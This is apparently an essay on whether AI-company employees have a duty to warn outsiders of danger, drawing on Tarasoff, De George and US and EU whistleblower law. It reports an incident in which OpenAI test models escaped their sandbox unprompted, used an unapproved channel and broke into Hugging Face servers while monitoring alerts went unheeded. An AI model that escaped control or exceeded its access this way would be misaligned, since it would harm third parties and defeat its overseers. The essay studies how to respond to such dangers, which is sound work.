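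The therapists argued that patients will not speak openly without an assurance of confidentiality. The majority accepted that confidentiality matters, and that therapists should not routinely reveal threats, since patients carry out few of them. But it held that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Even then, therapists may reveal only what is necessary to avert the danger, and must do so discreetly. The majority added that disclosure within these limits is not a breach of trust, and cited the American Medical Association's ethical principles, which already let doctors break a confidence to protect an individual or the community.

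Justice Clark argued in his dissent in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* that the new duty was "certain to result in a net increase in violence" because it sacrificed effective treatment to a system of warnings. Buckner and Firestone recalled in *Where the Public Peril Begins* (2000) that many observers thought the ruling was an aberration that other courts were unlikely to follow. However, most US states now require or allow therapists to warn in some circumstances.

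Like the therapist, an insider learns of a danger through work that depends on trust. If she helps run a risky test, her duty is in one way stronger than Moore's, because she is helping to create the risk and her duty not to harm people also applies. Moore did not make Poddar dangerous. But a therapist's promise of confidentiality includes an exception for danger, and an AI company's agreement may not. An AI insider also seldom knows who will be hurt, whereas Tarasoff was one identifiable woman.

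Clark's objection applies to AI companies too. If testers had to report every alarming result to outsiders, managers might order fewer tests, and staff might stop putting their worries in writing. This is a good reason to limit outside warnings to serious dangers that the company will not deal with, but a weak reason to stay silent once tests have revealed such a danger.

### De George's conditions

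De George developed his rule with the Ford Pinto in mind, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He offered it as a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. The wording that Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions* separates the conditions that make going public permissible from those that make it obligatory.

| Condition | Needed for permission? | Needed for a duty? |
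|---|---|---|
| The product will do serious and considerable harm | Yes | Yes |
| The insider has told her superiors of her concerns | Yes | Yes |
| If they don't satisfy her, she has exhausted the company's internal channels, including the board | Yes | Yes |
| She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer | No | Yes |
| She has strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm | No | Yes |

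Some writers hold that the conditions that make whistleblowing permissible also make it obligatory. *Whistle-blowing and morality* quotes an engineering ethics textbook by Martin and Schinzinger that takes this view. Writers who hold it often appeal to a professional engineering code that puts the public's safety ahead of duty to an employer. But an insider can have an excuse for not warning the public even when it would be permissible. It seems harsh to blame her for staying silent if she would lose everything she owns and nobody would listen.

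Ford's engineers could crash a car to see whether it caught fire, but nobody can test a model's worst possible effects that way, and there is no long record of AI disasters from which to calculate a rate. If the duty to warn requires near certainty that serious harm "will be done", hardly any warning about frontier AI will qualify until after a disaster. A better test is whether the insider has good reason to believe there is a substantial risk of serious harm. She doesn't have to predict the whole disaster. It could be enough that a model has escaped from one test and that the next test has no better safeguards.

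**Superiors and internal channels.** Telling a manager is usually easy, but exhausting every internal channel may take months, and a dangerous test may start sooner. Teaching material from TU Delft, a Dutch university, restates the requirement more realistically. It lets the insider skip internal steps that would be unreasonable given the risk to her and to others. If a model is attacking somebody's servers, for example, she may reasonably give a warning without waiting for the board's next quarterly meeting.

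**Convincing evidence.** Outsiders often can't check an AI insider's claim, because the company controls the model and the records. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, and METR thanked the company for setting a good precedent. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Outsiders have relied on OpenAI's own account and employees' statements to journalists for what staff noticed in May and June.

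An insider can sometimes avoid this problem by reporting a missing precaution instead of a forecast. Officials with access can check whether anyone is monitoring a particular test much more easily than whether it will end in catastrophe. TU Delft's version also accepts evidence that is "accessible" to the insider, so she could tell investigators which records to request without copying them herself.

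Oddly, De George requires good evidence for a duty to warn the public but not for permission to do so. Someone who publicly accuses a company on a hunch can do a lot of damage, especially if few readers can check the claim. An insider should therefore have evidence before she goes public, even if she has no duty to warn.

**Prevention.** Requiring "strong evidence" that a warning will work is too strict. Such evidence is almost impossible to get in advance, and Davis's paradox of failure rests on how often whistleblowers expect to fail, so the condition would free almost every AI insider from any duty to warn. Yet a lifeguard who has a one in three chance of reaching a drowning swimmer still has to try. TU Delft's version requires only good reason to believe that the warning will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost, but it would still excuse the lifeguard, because she will probably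 fail. Her duty depends on how much is at stake as well as on her chance of success.

### How probable and how specific

In *Tarasoff*, the American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court of California that therapists' predictions of violence are more often wrong than right. The majority replied that a therapist needs only the ordinary skill of the profession, and that a wrong judgement does not prove negligence. It added that the unreliability of such predictions would not excuse a therapist for keeping quiet about a patient who expected to try to assassinate the president. Justice Mosk agreed that the parents had a case because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. But he wanted a narrower rule, under which therapists would not be liable for failing to predict violence that their colleagues would have foreseen.

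In an earlier case, the same court had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. The majority saw no inconsistency, because committing a person takes away his liberty and warning a potential victim does not. The required probability therefore depends on what an unnecessary warning would do to other people.

The same reasoning applies to an AI insider, so a single threshold, such as the number of deaths that some laws specify, is a poor guide to her moral duty. She needs little more than a reasonable suspicion to ask a colleague to pause a test. She needs better grounds to tell a government agency, since an investigation takes up the company's time and may put innocent staff under suspicion. Before telling newspapers that the company is about to cause a disaster, she should be able to show why she believes it.

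A warning also has to be specific enough to act on. Poddar's threat was unusually specific, since Moore knew whom he meant to kill and roughly when. AI insiders will rarely know that much, but they don't always need to. An official can't act on a warning that "advanced AI may escape human control." But if an insider warns that "the company will test its strongest model next month, and nobody will be watching for an escape," the official knows what to ask about and how soon, even without a named victim.

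### A small chance of a very large harm

Suppose a security engineer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her company's tests will lead to an attack on hospitals that kills 5,000 people. If she tells officials, there is a 1 in 10 chance that they will prevent an attack that would otherwise happen. The law permits the report and so does her contract, so she breaks no promise. The expected number of lives saved is:

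1/1,000 × 1/10 × 5,000 = 0.5

She also thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance that speaking will end her career, which she counts as a tenth as bad as a death. Her expected cost, measured in lives, is:

1/2 × 1/10 = 0.05

The expected benefit of warning is ten times her own loss. If nobody else would lose anything, a consequentialist who accepts these figures will say that she must warn. The answer changes only if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 10,000, the point at which the expected benefit equals her loss of 0.05.

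A non-consequentialist could reach the same conclusion but would object to deciding by expected lives saved alone. For example, the engineer might raise the chance of prevention from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 by falsely telling officials that disaster is almost certain. The expected number of lives saved would rise to 2.5, which would justify the lie on that basis unless it did some large harm the calculation leaves out. A constraint against lying forbids it, though she may still describe the danger vividly as long as she gives the odds she believes.

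The sum also gives the engineer's own losses no more weight than anyone else's. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that people may give their own interests more weight than an impartial calculation would. If she may count her losses five times over, they rise to 0.25, and she still has to warn. If she may count them twenty times over, they rise to 1, and she may stay silent, although warning would be admirable. Nobody has a convincing way to set the multiplier, but most people's judgements about rescue imply that it is greater than one but finite.

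A third disagreement concerns who bears the risk. A therapist whose warning has an even chance of saving one known woman also saves half a life on average, so the sum treats the two warnings as equally valuable. Many non-consequentialists, though, think duties are owed to individuals and not to totals. The woman has a very strong claim to a warning. If the hospital attack could strike any of 50 million patients, the engineer's warning reduces each patient's chance of dying by only this much:

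1/1,000 × 1/10 × 5,000/50,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

None of those claims looks strong enough to require the engineer to speak when each is compared separately with an even chance of losing her career. But this method has an unattractive result, since spreading a danger over more people would weaken the duty to warn about it. Other non-consequentialists would consider the people who would actually die. Each of them would lose everything and could complain that the engineer said nothing. This approach seems better for large public dangers, where nobody can say beforehand who the victims will be.

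The calculation becomes unreliable when probabilities are very small. A one in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people gives 0.8 expected lives saved, again assuming a 1 in 10 chance of prevention, so it would rank above the hospital attack. Yet nobody can tell a one in a billion danger from a one in a trillion danger. The engineer can reasonably refuse to act on such figures unless something she has observed supports them. This is not a reason to dismiss all worries about human extinction, which some AI staff consider far more likely than one in a billion.

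### What OpenAI's staff owed before the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident happened while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models had fewer safeguards than the company's public products. Without instructions from any person, they got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The worst of the intrusion ended on 13 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models a week later, after Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

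Even outsiders could have foreseen the general danger. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, was far above the earlier trend. According to The Decoder's summary, Epoch thinks people could have predicted an attack of this kind, though hardly its details.

In late May an internal OpenAI team saw a model communicating through an unapproved channel and models reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have".

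Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees explicitly warned OpenAI's top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a summary of a New York Times investigation reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The investigation, based partly on internal emails, also reported the executives' answer that testing had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. The Financial Times also spoke to people who said OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*.

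An employee might know in early June what the internal team saw, and that nobody will be monitoring the models' reasoning during the coming tests. She works for the company creating the danger, so on the *Tarasoff* model she has more than a stranger's duty. Her first obligation is to tell somebody who can stop the tests. Telling her own manager might not be enough. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the improvised channel or understand its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Telling those leaders would not have broken any promise and might have changed what they did.

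The on-call staff who saw the alert in June had a different duty, because they could act on it themselves. Like therapists, they should be judged by what a reasonable person in their role would have concluded at the time, and the later attack does not prove that they were careless. But pausing a test is a smaller step than publicly accusing a company, so they needed only modest grounds to do it.

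If the executives had refused to act, the employee would have had a strong case for going to the board and then to government security officials. She could have told the officials that powerful models were running hacking tests without adequate monitoring. They would not have needed to know OpenAI's training methods or how the models got out. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It is much less clear whether officials could have made the company use such monitoring in June. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) considers an employee like her and concludes that it is unclear whether the law would have protected her.

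She would not have owed Hugging Face a specific warning in June, because nobody could have known that it would be the target. But anyone who saw the models breaking into its servers on 11 July should have told Hugging Face that day, even without permission, since its staff could have shut the models out. The case for telling the general public was always weaker, because most people could have done nothing with the information and a detailed account of the weaknesses might have helped other attackers.

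Hugging Face suffered a serious intrusion and lost private code, but the incident was not a mass-casualty disaster. Forlini points out that a similar attack on a bank or hospital could be worse. An employee in June would have had to consider both possibilities, and could not later have excused her silence by saying that the models happened to attack a target where the harm was smaller.

### Whistleblowing as an ordinary duty

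Ceva and Bocchiola argue instead that whistleblowing is a duty when it belongs to an organisation's own practices of public accountability. They regard individual dissent as praiseworthy but not obligatory. On this view, an organisation's members are answerable for how it uses its power and should have primary responsibility for overseeing that use, since they are usually the first to see it going wrong. Reporting a failure is then an ordinary part of the job, as it is for a pilot who notices a faulty instrument.

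The changes OpenAI announced after the incident partly establish such a practice. The company promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An engineer who stops a test under that rule is following company policy, and anyone who wants the test to continue has to explain why it is safe.

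The theory is less helpful when the organisation has no such practice or ignores it. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives had already done what a good internal practice would require. If their duty depended entirely on the organisation, a company could reduce its employees' duties by refusing to listen to them. Ceva and Bocchiola can reply that the members then have a duty to build a better practice, but that could take a year, which may be too long for the people in danger.

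A duty of rescue can exist without an institution. A passer-by who sees someone drowning in a pond has to help, even if he is alone and the town never hired a lifeguard. So it seems that an insider's lone warning can sometimes be a duty, and not only praiseworthy. In their survey of theories, Ceva and Bocchiola themselves recommend considering the individual and organisational views together. The organisational duty explains why warning should be routine inside a company, and the duty of rescue explains why an insider may still have to warn outsiders when that routine fails.

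Santoro argues that whistleblowing should be a last resort rather than a common practice. That is sensible for disclosure outside the company, but it would be dangerous advice for reporting inside it, because an engineer who waits until every other option has failed may report an escaping model too late.

### False alarms

An insider's mistaken warning can harm other people. It might lead a company to delay a test that would have revealed a real danger, or officials might spend months investigating it and take the next warning less seriously. The *Tarasoff* majority called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for saving lives, but it was considering therapists who warn about one patient at a time.

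The engineer's calculation left out this drawback. If 1,000 insiders each reported a separate danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true, on average one of them would be warning of a disaster that was coming. An agency with twenty investigators couldn't treat all 1,000 reports as emergencies. But the other 999 insiders would not have been wrong if they had stated the odds accurately, just as a fire inspector is not wrong to report faulty wiring in a house that never burns down.

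An insider who warns should separate what she saw from what she infers, say how likely she thinks the harm is, and mention any evidence against her claim. If there is time, she should also ask a knowledgeable colleague to look for an innocent explanation. An employee who tells officials that a test has no monitoring, when another team has been monitoring it, has carelessly wasted their time.

### How much an insider has to sacrifice

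People who warn the public can lose a great deal, and they may achieve nothing. *Why Would I Be a Whistleblower?* (2020), a review of Ceva and Bocchiola's book, treats both facts as part of the moral problem. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who say it punished them for being outspoken about safety. The company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The three were safety staff who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

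The competing accounts do not establish that the firings were retaliation, but an employee deciding whether to speak has to consider the possibility. Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing, and she denied the reason it gave. Sayidali and colleagues also point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, which may discourage other employees.

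If the duty to rescue requires only a slight or moderate sacrifice, it depends heavily on an insider's circumstances. This supports Kenyon's view that privileged employees have a stronger duty to speak. A contractor on a temporary visa may have an excuse that a senior researcher lacks, especially if the researcher knows the same facts and could speak instead.

People who help create a danger can also be asked to give up more than bystanders. A driver who knocks down a cyclist has to stop and call an ambulance, even if he will lose his licence and his livelihood, whereas a witness who would lose as much by helping might have an excuse. Similarly, an engineer who is running unsafe tests owes more to the people at risk than an accountant who only hears about them. The engineer could not justify continuing the tests by saying that stopping them would hurt her career.

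The personal risk of going to the press does not excuse an insider from warning people in less risky ways. She may reasonably refuse to give up her career for a newspaper story that probably won't change anything, but she must still email the head of security and, if that fails, find out whether she can speak to officials in confidence.

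## Internal channels and legal protection

Under most accounts of whistleblowing, including De George's and Santoro's, an insider should try internal channels before going public. This gives the company a chance to fix the problem without a breach of confidentiality. Someone there may also know an innocent explanation, which would prevent a false alarm. And the company can act faster than anyone outside it. It could withdraw the evaluator's false report in an afternoon, while an agency might need weeks to understand her test logs.

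Most whistleblowers seem to raise their concerns internally first. A journalist who worked on the Snowden files observed in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that whistleblowers usually raise a concern informally more than once, and that almost all have tried an official channel without success before they approach the media or legislators.

Reporting internally first can be risky, however. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The insider had first reported internally in 75% of successful cases and in 95% of documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups, so they can't be used to calculate how the risk of retaliation differs between insiders who reported internally first and those who didn't. Part of the difference between the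 figures may also be that an employer can't punish someone for a confidential report it never hears about.

The National Whistleblower Center, a US non-profit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. That may be good advice for personal safety, but an insider who has promised confidentiality also owes the company a fair chance to correct itself.

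She no longer owes the lab that chance when an internal report would be pointless or dangerous. If executives have already rejected the same warning from two colleagues, a third attempt is probably futile. She need not wait for an answer if the harm could come first. Nor does she have to report to the people she is accusing, who might destroy the evidence. The evaluator's managers had her results before the false report came out, so she would gain little by telling them again. But the directors may not know that the report was false. She should tell them, or a compliance team that doesn't answer to her managers, unless she has evidence that they were part of the deception.

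### What the companies promise

OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) treated an AI safety concern as a report of misconduct only if someone had broken a law or a company policy. Staff who only thought a launch was unwise had to raise this with the team responsible for it. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which replaced the 2024 version in January 2026, covers any good-faith concern that a model could harm people.

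Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing severe risks from its models. It leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had said in a survey response that it also protects reports made outside the company, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

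| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | A manager, human resources, the legal team or a hotline | The same, plus a compliance team that can take safety concerns to a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside recipients | Agencies that enforce laws | Any authority, including Congress, with no need to tell OpenAI first | Not the subject of this policy, though Anthropic says it protects external reports |
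| Non-disparagement terms | Dropped from standard exit agreements earlier that year | No new limit | Dropped from standard severance agreements in 2024 |

None of these policies gives staff a general right to go to the press, and OpenAI's current policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. When OpenAI (2026) announced that policy, it wrote that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures, for which the law forbids employers to retaliate.

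If the evaluator worked under OpenAI's 2026 policy, the way she described her concern would affect how the company handled it. When someone reports a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The evaluator's managers had all the information, so the team might conclude that they had made a decision she disliked. If she reported a suspected breach of law or policy, that could lead to a formal investigation, in which someone gathers documents and interviews those involved. She should therefore report both that the model is dangerous and that the company published a false statement.

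AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company, but found serious gaps. OpenAI does not explain how independent its compliance team is from its lawyers and executives, and it offers no appeal. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable where the law doesn't already prohibit retaliation, because US technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss staff at will.

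Anthropic's channel has a similar weakness. In December 2025 the Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, so a report that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules would go to someone with a large stake in the outcome. But Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system, including through external reviews. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had still not published their policies in January 2026, according to AIWI. One company, which AIWI's founder declined to name to Transformer, had responded to the group's campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

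### When a contract cannot keep an insider silent

As written, the evaluator's confidentiality agreement forbids her to tell even the police about the test results. US courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but they also give great weight to freedom of contract, so an agreement that hides wrongdoing is not automatically void. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that an agreement can deter people even when a court might not enforce it.

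The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act allows a person to reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator at an AI lab could show a lawyer her logs under the Act if she suspected that the company had broken the law, but not if she thought its conduct was dangerous yet legal.

The other is SEC Rule 21F-17, which makes it unlawful to impede anyone from communicating with the SEC about possible securities violations. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule applies whether or not an agreement actually stopped a particular employee. Lawyers for OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC in 2024 that the company's agreements broke the agency's rules. The agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before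 raising concerns with regulators, though OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures. If the evaluator believed the false report had misled investors, she could tell the SEC even if her contract forbade it, but the rule would not help her talk to a public health agency.

### California's law

Most companies that develop frontier models are headquartered in California, where Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers from retaliating against employees who report a suspected violation of any law to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. AI staff used to have difficulty identifying a violation to report. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold described a hypothetical company that misrepresented its safety tests after finding that its model could plan devastating cyberattacks. They thought it highly uncertain whether this would be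 illegal.

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, largely settles the question for the biggest developers. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The ban applies to a company that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both conditions. If the evaluator's company also meets them, any employee who reasonably believes that its safety report breaks this rule, including the accountant who found the logs, may tell the authorities.

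SB 53 also protects some reports of danger when nobody has broken a law. The danger must be specific and substantial, and must result from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

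- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold gives some strange results. Suppose a model seems likely to cause ten separate accidents that kill 40 people each. The accidents would kill 400 people in total, but none would be large enough to count. An OpenAI employee who foresaw only the intrusion and loss of private code at Hugging Face would probably not have met the threshold either. She would have needed to show that the company was also breaking a law, for example by not following its published safety framework.

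Only "covered employees" may use this second route. They are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. That almost certainly includes the evaluator but not the accountant. SB 53 doesn't cover contractors at all, although frontier companies often hire them to test models.

Under SB 53, the evaluator would do better to report the false statement than the danger. Her own test results give her reasonable cause to believe that the statement was materially false or misleading, which is all she needs to report it. She could report the danger only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the model's help was expert-level and that more than 50 people could be hurt.

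Her confidentiality agreement could not lawfully stop either report. Under SB 53, as reproduced by FindLaw, a developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these disclosures. The largest developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company does not have to share it with that director. This addresses one way an internal channel can fail, but the managers who run the channel could still be friends of the accused.

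Critics think SB 53 protects too few people. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that several early supporters of the law regretted how far legislators had narrowed it. The fine for retaliation is also at most $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more. The criticism is strongest for contractors and for dangers below the law's threshold. Employees who discover that one of the biggest developers has made a false safety claim are considerably better off than they were before the law.

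### Laws with a lower threshold

New York's general whistleblower law protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. Illinois has a similar test for all employees in the state. An evaluator in either state could report the weapon results without proving that the company had broken a law or that 50 people might be hurt.

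No federal law gives the same protection to private AI staff in general. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would protect insiders who report a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees have had protection under almost the same test for decades. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of models that contribute to psychotic episodes in some users, which is a specific danger to public health but probably not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

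Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase about the company's response. They object that an insider would have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company had handled it badly, and that the company could cite any response, however superficial, as its defence. An insider usually can't see everything the company has done, so it is unfair to make her job depend on judging its response correctly, even if, as a supporter of the phrase could argue, nobody needs to report a problem the company has already fixed.

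The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and no contract could waive its protection. However, it probably leaves out people who work for independent testing organisations, because their contract is with the organisation and not with the AI company they might need to report. The remedies include reinstatement and twice the lost back pay, but it is unclear whether back pay includes shares that an employee has not yet earned. According to one set of self-reported figures, equity makes up between 44% and 57% of a typical Anthropic engineer's pay. If a court counted only cash, the doubled back pay would roughly equal the total pay that engineer had lost.

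In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, but the final law may not include the whistleblower amendment. An insider should not rely on either proposal unless she, or preferably her lawyer, has found it in a law signed by the president.

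### Europe and the stock market

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including former employees, job applicants and contractors. The EU's AI Act adds protections for whistleblowers who work with AI companies, and in November 2025 the EU launched a tool for reporting to it securely.

European law is unusual in also protecting some people who go public. According to an appendix to OpenAI's 2026 policy, an insider may have protection if she reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent or manifest danger. She may also have it if she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone might conceal or destroy the evidence. These conditions resemble those under which she may stop relying on internal channels, but they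 also excuse her from relying on the authorities.

Stock-market listings could add some protection in the United States. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. Google DeepMind's parent company and Meta are already listed. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing their first share offerings in early September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), so the planned listings did not yet protect their staff. A listed company's false safety report could count as fraud if it misled shareholders about something that mattered to the company's value. The US Supreme Court has held that the act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors, so it might help some of the outside testers whom SB 53 omits. The act would not protect someone who reported a danger that the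 company had honestly disclosed.

If an AI lab listed its shares on a stock exchange, employees who reported concerns internally would still not be protected under every financial law. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, a separate law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside the company and not to the SEC. An employee who follows the usual moral advice and reports only to the compliance team therefore has less protection under that law than one who also reports to the SEC.

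### Whom the evaluator may tell

The evaluator's legal position depends on where she works and on what she reports.

| Rule | Recipients it allows or protects | What she would have to be reporting | Does it protect a leak to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California law, including SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside with power to act | A materially false safety statement, or a catastrophic risk | No |
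| Defend Trade Secrets Act | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of law | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | The SEC | A possible securities violation | No |
| New York law | A supervisor or a public body | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger | No |
| EU law | The company or a designated authority | A breach of EU law | Only in limited circumstances |
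| The federal bill, if enacted | Someone inside with power to act, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress | A violation of federal law, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | No |

If she is an employee in California and her company is large enough to be covered by SB 53, she can lawfully report the matter to the state attorney general, who runs a hotline for such reports. She can take her logs to a lawyer first. None of the American rules make it safe for her to give the logs to a newspaper, even if her accusation is entirely true.

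Companies use contracts against people who go public. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, published a book criticizing the company, Facebook enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting the book. The federal bill would stop companies from using such clauses against protected disclosures, but those disclosures don't include books for the general public.

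Gitau and colleagues want Congress to also protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. They acknowledge that this would be unprecedented in the United States. The risk of publishing weapon instructions is a reason to restrict what insiders may disclose, but it does not justify removing all protection from someone who tells the public, without technical details, that officials have ignored a serious danger.

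### The dismissal of an OpenAI safety executive

A legal right to report is of limited use to an employee who can't prove that her employer punished her for using it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 had raised concerns about child safety and objected to a product launch. The company's stated reason was "sexual discrimination against a male employee", an accusation she flatly denied.

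She lost her job within weeks of objecting, which is consistent with retaliation but also with a genuine complaint from a colleague around the same time. Both could be true if managers would have treated the complaint more leniently had they found her less troublesome. The public accounts do not show which explanation is correct.

When a company has mixed motives like these, SB 53 requires the employee to first show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Another California law, SB 497, makes the first step easier by presuming retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the company can rebut that presumption.

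These rules apply only if the employee's objection was a protected report. Concerns about child safety would rarely meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. Under California's general law, the executive would need to have reported something she reasonably believed was illegal, and telling colleagues that a launch was a bad idea might not be enough. An insider who expects trouble should therefore put her concern in writing, name the law or published commitment she thinks the company is breaking, and talk to a lawyer before there is a dispute about her own conduct.

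### What the law changes morally

A legal right to report to officials affects what the evaluator owes her company. If California bars the company from making or enforcing a contract that would stop her from reporting to the attorney general, the company has no fair claim to her silence toward that office. The limits on how much she should reveal still apply.

A safe official route also weakens the case for going to the press. The attorney general's staff can examine the evaluator's logs without showing weapon instructions to the public, and a company that makes false statements in breach of SB 53 faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The evaluator should normally give the staff time to act before telling anyone else.

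Her position would be worse if the company had released the same dangerous model without saying anything false. As a covered employee, she might still be able to report the risk safely. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. It adds that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make them change what they are doing. If officials told her they could do nothing, she would have a stronger reason to warn the public, but the law would no longer protect her if she did.

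Someone at an independent testing organisation may have no safe official way to raise concerns. If so, she has a stronger case for going public than an evaluator who does, because she can't warn people in a less damaging way without risking her livelihood. But she could also lose her livelihood by going public, so it is harder to argue that she has a duty to do it, even if she is permitted to.

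## Resignations and public letters from 2024 to 2026

Most of the AI insiders who became best known between 2024 and 2026 had little need of whistleblower laws, because they spoke to the public through resignation posts and open letters that revealed few facts their employers could call secret. They largely kept their promises of confidentiality, but they gave the public less to act on than the evaluator could with one sentence about her tests.

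### Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as the technology blogger paddo (2026) quotes in *I Agree With Jacob*. That was an opinion about the company's priorities, but Leike also revealed an internal fact when he said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A confidentiality agreement as broad as the evaluator's would, as written, forbid even that remark. But no rival could build anything with the information, so the usual reason for secrecy hardly applied.

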